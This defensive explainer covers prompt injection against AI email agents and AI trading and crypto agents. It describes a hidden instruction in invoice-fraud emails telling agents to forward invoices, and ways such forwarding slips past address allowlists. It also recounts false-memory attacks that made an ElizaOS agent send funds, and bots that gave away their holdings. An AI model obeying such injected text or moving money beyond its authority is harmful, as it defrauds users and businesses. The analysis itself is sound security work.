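On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security, which sells email protection, observed an invoice fraud that hid a second message for AI agents. The company's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists the original report, "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents", dated 26 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail.

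The visible text was a familiar invoice scam, sent mostly to financial controllers and apparently from a co-founder or chief executive of their own company. It included an invoice for about $88,000 from a supposed cybersecurity supplier, a 10% discount that would soon expire, and a fake earlier conversation. The emails also contained a hidden instruction to forward the email and its PDF to what looked like an accounts payable address at the same company. If an agent did so, the people who pay bills would receive the invoice from a colleague's email account.

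Sublime had seen few attacks of this kind. In June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reported that almost all the injections the company had found in real emails tried to make AI security tools classify a malicious email as harmless. Invisible characters don't prove that an email targets an assistant, because attackers also use them to evade filters, as in a large phishing campaign that Microsoft (2026) found. Two weeks before Sublime's discovery, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had also found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

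No agent is known to have acted on the October instruction. Trent reports only Sublime's own tests, in which some models never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. Trent gives no numbers, and the tests don't show how often an agent with a forwarding tool would have forwarded the invoice.

The campaign is therefore evidence of what attackers are trying, but no product is known to have failed. It could have succeeded only if the model followed the hidden text and the harness let the model forward mail unasked. Trent recommends removing invisible characters before the text reaches the model, which would have deleted this instruction.

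A rule that allows mail only within the company would not have blocked the forwarding, because the recipient's address was on the company's domain. The address also contained a plus sign followed by a tag. Many mail services ignore such tags when delivering mail, so an attacker can write one mailbox's address in many ways. A gateway that compares the whole address with a short list of allowed addresses would have refused the message, unless the list contained that exact version.

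### Five designs for the invoice request

Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the September invoice to the accountant, and the assistant has just read a hostile email. The table covers the case where the email can determine everything the model writes, and the developer has already blocked data from leaving through links, images and browsing.

| Design | What the injected instruction could still achieve | Useful work the user loses |
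|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | A false answer, or a summary that leaves out a warning from the bank | Help with writing and sending the email |
| Drafts only | A draft with the wrong recipient, file or text, which the user may send | Sending while the user is away |
| Sending to known contacts | Any file the assistant can read goes to any contact | First messages to new people |
| Recipients fixed by the user | The wrong file or a harmful note goes to the accountant | Mail to anyone else until the user changes the setting |
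| Delayed sending | Anything an ordinary send tool allows, if nobody cancels in time | Replies that people need within minutes |

Read-only access loses most of its security benefit if data can still leave by other routes. EchoLeak, for example, extracted data through an assistant that couldn't send mail at all. Even with those routes closed, the user may act on a false answer. If the assistant gives the stranger's address as the accountant's, the user may send the invoice there by hand.

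Letting an assistant draft emails but not send them preserves more of its usefulness. Nylas, a company that sells email software to developers, estimates that 80% of useful email-agent work, such as sorting, summarising and drafting, doesn't require the ability to send. That figure is best treated as a rule of thumb, but it suggests that many assistants have permission to send email and rarely need it.

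In a drafts-only design, the protection depends on the user's attention. Someone who checks the recipient and the wording may not open the attachment to see whether it is the September invoice or a payslip. The software also has to make sure only the user can press "Send". Considus' server has an `organise` mode that lets the assistant file, label and draft mail, but leaves out the five tools that send it. Leaving those out is enough if the assistant can reach the mailbox only through that server.

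### Who counts as a known contact

Considus' server allows mail only to known contacts, and it records where it has seen each address. An address becomes known when it appears in the From, To, Cc or Reply-To line of a message. If it has appeared only in the body of an email or in an attachment, the server refuses to send to it, and no argument in the tool call can change that. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't edit.

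This check stops the assistant from sending the invoice to a new address named in the text of a hostile email. But the sender's address is in the From line, so a stranger becomes a known contact just by writing to the user. If the email induces the assistant to reply with the invoice attached, the reply would pass the check. The sender could also make a second address known by putting it in the Cc line.

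A stricter rule could count only people the user has personally written to, or whose addresses the user has entered by hand. Replies from the assistant wouldn't count, since otherwise one bad reply would make a stranger a permanent contact. This rule would cause little inconvenience for someone who writes mostly to the same few people, but a business that depends on enquiries from new customers could no longer reply to them automatically.

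Considus' server also requires `confirmed=true` in the call before it sends an email. The model is supposed to add this only after showing the user the recipient, subject and text. Considus calls it "a speed bump and not a wall", because the model writes the confirmation itself.

### Fixed recipients and delays

Fixing the recipient in advance works best for the invoice because the accountant's address rarely changes. If the user also selects the invoice on screen, a hostile email can't change the recipient or the file.

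Delaying outgoing email can protect secrets that expire quickly. A password-reset link usually works for only a short time, so if an assistant's outbox holds every email for longer than that, a stolen link will have expired by the time it reaches the attacker. Delay doesn't protect a contract or a payslip, which stays useful to a thief. Holding every email also slows the user's own urgent messages. A harness could reduce these delays by holding only messages that have attachments or go to new recipients.

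A developer can combine these designs. The assistant could send an invoice immediately if the user has fixed the recipient and selected the file. It could save every other outgoing email as a draft for the user to send with one click.

### Harmful mail to a permitted recipient

All of these address rules allow a harmful message to be sent to the right person. Suppose the hostile email makes the assistant change only the covering note, so that the accountant receives the correct invoice with a false statement that a supplier has a new bank account. The recipient is on the list, the file is the one the user chose, and the assistant has sent only one email. The accountant has good reason to trust the note because it comes from the client's real address. The loss occurs later, when the accountant pays the wrong account.

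An attack can also spread through permitted recipients. If the assistant forwards the hostile email to a colleague, the colleague's assistant may read it, and a rule that trusts known contacts will accept the sender. Radware had to send its copies from an outside server, but an assistant with a send tool could send them itself.

For the invoice, ordinary code can write the note from a fixed template, so the model contributes no text. If the user wants something more personal, a separate call to the model can write it using only the user's request and the invoice details, provided no earlier step has copied text from the hostile email into those details.

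Neither method works when the user asks the assistant to answer a question from the accountant, because the reply has to depend on incoming mail. The assistant can leave the reply as a draft, but the user may miss one false sentence in a long message, so the recipient also needs a way to check it. Trent recommends that a person control any change to bank details and confirm it by calling back. This works whether a fraudster, a deceived assistant or a careless colleague wrote the email.

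## Trading and payments

A person can call a supplier to confirm a change of bank details before paying an invoice. A trading agent has less opportunity for such a check, because an exchange may fill its order in under a second and the seller has no duty to take the shares back.

### From a sentence to an order

Suppose a user writes, "Put $5,000 into Acme, but don't pay more than $50 a share." Acme is an invented company, and the developer has given the model a tool called `place_order(symbol, side, quantity, limit_price)`. The model first requests the current price, which is $49.60, and then writes this call:

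```json
{
  "name": "place_order",
  "arguments": {
    "symbol": "ACME",
    "side": "buy",
    "quantity": 100,
    "limit_price": 50.00
  }
}
```

The limit price is the most the buyer will pay for each share, so this order can cost at most 100 × $50 = $5,000 before fees. The harness sends the order to the broker with a token that identifies the account. The broker checks that the account holds enough money and passes the order to an exchange or another trading firm, which fills it if someone will sell at $50 or less. The order may fill only partly or not at all. The broker's first reply usually confirms only that it has accepted the order, so a model that then writes "You now own 100 shares" may be wrong.

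The US broker Robinhood offers a similar set of tools through an MCP server. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten, including `review_equity_order`, which simulates an order and returns warnings, and `place_equity_order`, which places it. The warnings go to the model, so they protect the customer only if the model acts on them or a program rejects orders that have not been reviewed.

### Four ways to end up with the wrong trade

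An unwanted trade can have four quite different causes, and software outside the model can do more about some than others.

| Failure | Example | What software can block | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread instruction | The user wanted $100 of Acme, and the model orders 100 shares | Orders above a size limit | A wrong order within the limit |
| False market information | A faulty feed reports twice the real price, or a fake article announces a takeover | Orders far from an independent price | A purchase at the right price for a false reason |
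| Injected order | A hostile post gets the agent to buy a stock that the attacker owns | Stocks that aren't on the user's list, and transfers out of the account | A purchase of a listed stock |
| Bad decision, faithfully executed | The user asks for Acme, and its price halves | Spending beyond a budget | The loss on the money spent |

Trading requests in ordinary English can be ambiguous. One of Robinhood's sample requests is to buy $100 of a stock whenever it drops at least 2% within a day. If the stock falls by 6%, the agent might buy once or three times, and it might measure the fall from yesterday's close or from today's high. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) gives a vaguer example, a request to reduce exposure if volatility rises sharply. A developer can have the model turn such a request into an exact rule and show it to the user, who can correct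 any misreading before ordinary code carries it out.

False market information is harder to screen for than a prompt injection, because a fake article about a takeover needn't contain any instructions. Software can check a quoted price against a second source, but it has no similar way to verify the news.

If the user chose the stock and the agent bought it as asked, neither the model nor the harness malfunctioned. A spending limit can still reduce the user's losses, but it restricts good and bad investments alike.

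### The market access rule

Brokers had to control automated orders long before language models could place them. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. It covers any broker that trades directly on an exchange or lets customers trade through the broker's connection.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires these brokers to reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for the customer or the firm as a whole. They must also reject orders that look like mistakes. Under SEC guidance, this includes checking each order against price and size limits. The rule also covers bursts of orders over a short period and orders that look like duplicates.

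According to the SEC's adopting release, available from GovInfo, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive" control. A customer's agent can't raise the broker's threshold, just as a program can't tamper with a reference monitor.

Brokers can set these controls badly. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's self-regulator FINRA, reports that some firms set unreasonable capital thresholds or left certain types of order out of their price checks. The thresholds also serve a different purpose from a customer's own budget. A broker may have no reason to refuse a $200,000 order from someone with $200,000 in cash, even if that person meant to spend $2,000.

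### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code to the system that sent its orders to the market. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to SEC figures reported by Courthouse News. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's code did the wrong thing very quickly, and no control stopped it in time. No language model or attacker was involved. The market access rule was already in force, and Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had violated the rule.

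The SEC found that, before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error in the router. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the emails weren't designed as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them. Notifications after each trade have the same weakness when an agent trades faster than its user checks their phone, whereas a limit that blocks the next order works even if nobody reads a message.

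### A limit of $100,000 a day

A user or developer can add tighter limits in a gateway between the harness and the broker. The rule for purchases might be:

```text
refuse a purchase if
    quantity × limit_price is more than $5,000, or
    the gateway has already passed on 20 purchases today, or
    limit_price is more than 2% above the reference price, or
    the account doesn't hold enough cash to pay in full
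```

However badly the model behaves, its purchases in one day can't exceed

20 × $5,000 = $100,000.

The price band limits how much of this the agent can waste by overpaying. If it pays 2% too much every time, the overpayment is at most about

0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000.

The exact figure is $1,961, because the $100,000 already includes the extra 2%.

Neither limit protects the user if the share price falls after the purchase. If the shares fall by 30% the following week, the user loses about $30,000, and if the company fails, the user can lose everything spent. The agent can also buy another $100,000 of shares the next day, unless the account runs out of cash. The amount in the account is therefore another important limit, as long as the agent can't borrow or move money in.

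The $2,000 also depends on where the reference price comes from. Suppose the gateway uses the price of the last trade, and the stock trades so rarely that the agent's own purchases set that price. Each order can then be 2% higher than the one before, and the twentieth can reach

1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49

times the starting price. Measured against that starting price, the day's overpayment would be about $18,200, nine times the intended maximum. Someone who already owned the stock could sell into these purchases. Fixing the reference price each morning would prevent this, but it would also block legitimate purchases on a day when the whole market rose by 3%.

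Sales need a limit too, because a cap on purchases alone would let the agent sell the user's entire pension in an afternoon. Also, if the agent buys at 2% above the reference price and sells at 2% below it, each $5,000 round trip loses $196, and twenty lose about $3,900.

### False memories in cryptocurrency agents

Cryptocurrency agents are a useful test of injected instructions because a completed transfer can't be reversed. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose bots together managed more than $25 million.

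The researchers connected an ElizaOS agent to an account on X and to a cryptocurrency wallet. They then replied to one of its posts with a request for a small payment, and the agent sent 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then on the real one. ElizaOS kept the wallet's private key away from the model, but the model could still call the tool that used the key.

Marking outside text as data and telling the agent not to obey it stopped this simple attack. The researchers then attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS stored conversations from every user and platform in one database and drew on them for later requests. On the chat service Discord, the researchers sent a message containing a made-up record of earlier conversations, followed by a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When someone later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money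 to the researchers' address.

To measure the problem, Patlan and colleagues extended AgentDojo with cryptocurrency tasks such as transfers, trades and votes. Attacks through tool results almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four models in the main test, but attacks using false memories succeeded in 55.1% of cases against the most advanced model. The false-memory tests started with the memory already in place, so they measure how strongly it influences the model, not how easily an attacker can plant it.

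Fine-tuning helped much more than warnings in the prompt. Training on examples with false memories cut the success rate of attacks on an open 14-billion-parameter model from 85.1% to 1.7% (2 of 121 attacks), while the warnings stopped only around 30% of attacks. The test attacks were of the same kind as those in the training data and weren't adapted to get around this defense.

A check outside the model could have blocked the diverted transfer without any training. If the user had typed the recipient's address, the gateway could have compared it with the address in the call. ElizaOS had no such check.

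### Two agents that gave their money away

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that posted about cryptocurrency on X, transferred out 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. Its maintainer said an attacker had broken into the dashboard that controlled the agent and queued replies that prompted the transfer. Training the model to distrust strangers would have done little to prevent this, because the instructions came through its owner's dashboard. A fixed cap on transfers would have limited the loss if the attacker couldn't change it from there.

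Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes the other case, which involved no break-in. In February 2026, an OpenAI employee built a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde, funded it with $50,000 and instructed it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, the bot sent a stranger on X all its holdings, worth about $250,000 by its own account, instead of the intended small tip. A program that refused any tip above $100 would have stopped the transfer, whatever caused the model's error.

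Both cases involved cryptocurrency wallets, where an agent that holds the key can usually send the entire balance to anyone. An agent that can trade in a brokerage account but not withdraw from it can lose money on bad trades, but it can't directly transfer the money to someone else.

### What brokers now allow

At least ten brokers and software vendors connected AI agents to live customer accounts in the first half of 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. Robinhood began in late May, and by early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for their agents, The Information reported, or about one for every 400 of its 27.7 million customers.

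Finder compared the terms and safeguards of several companies in August. The table combines its findings with those of Finance Magnates.

| Company | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | A separate account that the customer funds, with a notification for each trade |
| Coinbase | An isolated sub-account, with caps on capital and trade size and a choice of permitted assets |
| eToro | A funded sub-account with a set budget |
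| Public | The customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi | The customer sets the trading rules beforehand and can test them on past prices |

Coinbase's isolation is optional. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the June launch that an agent could instead draw on the main account, and that the company would add rules on trade size and spending "soon". Customers could therefore let agents trade without those controls at first. According to The Defiant, agents could also trade derivatives from the start. A derivative's value depends on the price of something else, and a small movement in that price can wipe out the money put in. Robinhood started more narrowly, letting agents buy and sell shares but not bet on a fall in their price.

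Robinhood's separate account limits what a connected agent can trade, but the agent can still read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*. The same page suggests asking the agent to study news and social media, where a stranger could post a prompt injection. If the agent has another tool that can send data out, the injection could expose the customer's whole portfolio. Robinhood can refuse an order, but it doesn't control the agent's other tools.

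Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* advertises a review of each trade that is on by default, but the overview warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. This suggests that approval can depend on the agent's settings. If so, the customer has less protection than with a broker that holds each order until the customer responds.

Limits on individual accounts do little when many agents make the same mistake. The News International reports FINRA's warning that agents trained on the same information may all trade in the same direction. If 70,000 agents read one false article and each bought $5,000 of the same stock, their orders would total $350 million, and every order could be within its owner's limits.

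### Signed payment mandates

When an agent tries to make a purchase, the shop has to know whether the customer authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with *mandates*, digital records that a person or program signs with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature and detect any changes to the record.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a linked Payment Mandate for the money. Each can be open or closed. Suppose a user wants size 9 running shoes for at most $120. Before leaving the agent to shop, the user signs an open mandate containing those conditions. The agent finds a pair for $115, and a closed mandate then records that checkout. According to AP2's documentation, either the user or the agent can authorise the closed mandate.

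The merchant can verify the signatures and confirm that the mandate refers to this cart. If the user signed only the conditions, a program can also check that the cart meets them. The protocol moves no money, as the payments company Eco points out, so a card network or bank still has to make the payment. If the user later disputes it, the mandates serve as evidence.

How much the evidence proves depends on what the user signed. In the protocol's original version, as PayPal describes it, the merchant signed the cart to promise to fulfil it, and a user who was present signed the same cart to approve it. The user's signature then covers one list of goods at one price. An absent user signs only a set of conditions, so the signature proves that the user authorised some purchase that meets them, but not that the user would have chosen the one that was made.

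The mandate would still be valid if the $115 shoes cost $70 at another shop, if a planted review had steered the agent to them, or if the user had meant a British size 9 and received an American size 9. A signature also doesn't prove that the key's owner made it, since a thief with an unlocked phone may be able to use the key.

Mandates are still better than giving an agent a card number. If a merchant tries to charge $1,150, the charge no longer matches the signed price, and if a stranger alters the cart, the signature becomes invalid. Tighter conditions leave the agent fewer decisions, and a user who names the exact model of shoe and the shop has already made nearly all of them.

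### Who answers for the order

Brokers' contracts put the risk on the customer. Robinhood's terms for agent trading state, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents." Finder found that every platform it reviewed made the customer responsible for investment decisions. SIPC, the US investor protection scheme, replaces assets that go missing when a broker fails but doesn't cover bad trades.

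A contract between a broker and its customer doesn't determine the broker's duties to regulators. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* reminds firms that its rules are technology neutral and continue to apply when firms use AI. An agent's order that reaches the market through a broker's connection still has to pass that broker's pre-trade controls.

FINRA suggests in its newest annual report that firms give their own agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). FINRA also recommends detailed logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. These suggestions concern agents that a firm uses in its own business, but they still contrast sharply with products designed to let a customer's agent trade.

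Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued its own update on 24 November 2026. Under it, a regulated firm and its senior managers keep their obligations when the firm develops or deploys an agent, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Responsibility is clear when the bank supplies the agent, but less clear when a customer connects an outside company's model to a broker that has never tested it.

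The FCA's *Mills Review*, published in July, expected that consumers would soon have agents acting for them, but advised against rushing to write rules. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it concluded that people must be able to give an agent limited authority, which they can withdraw and others can verify. The review also noted that Britain has no definition of an agent's identity, so a broker has no standard way to establish which agent is acting and for whom.

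Eight Democrats in the US Congress asked the SEC in June to explain by 31 July the legal responsibilities of brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, argued that brokers' disclaimers leave it unclear who is legally responsible. A personal blogger had found no public reply by 13 August (elmerdata.ai, 2026, *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*).

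According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had earlier listed a related question as a possible subject for new rules: how the legal definition of a broker applies to software that people use to trade. If that definition came to include an AI company's trading assistant, the company could take on a broker's duties, and its contracts with customers couldn't remove them.
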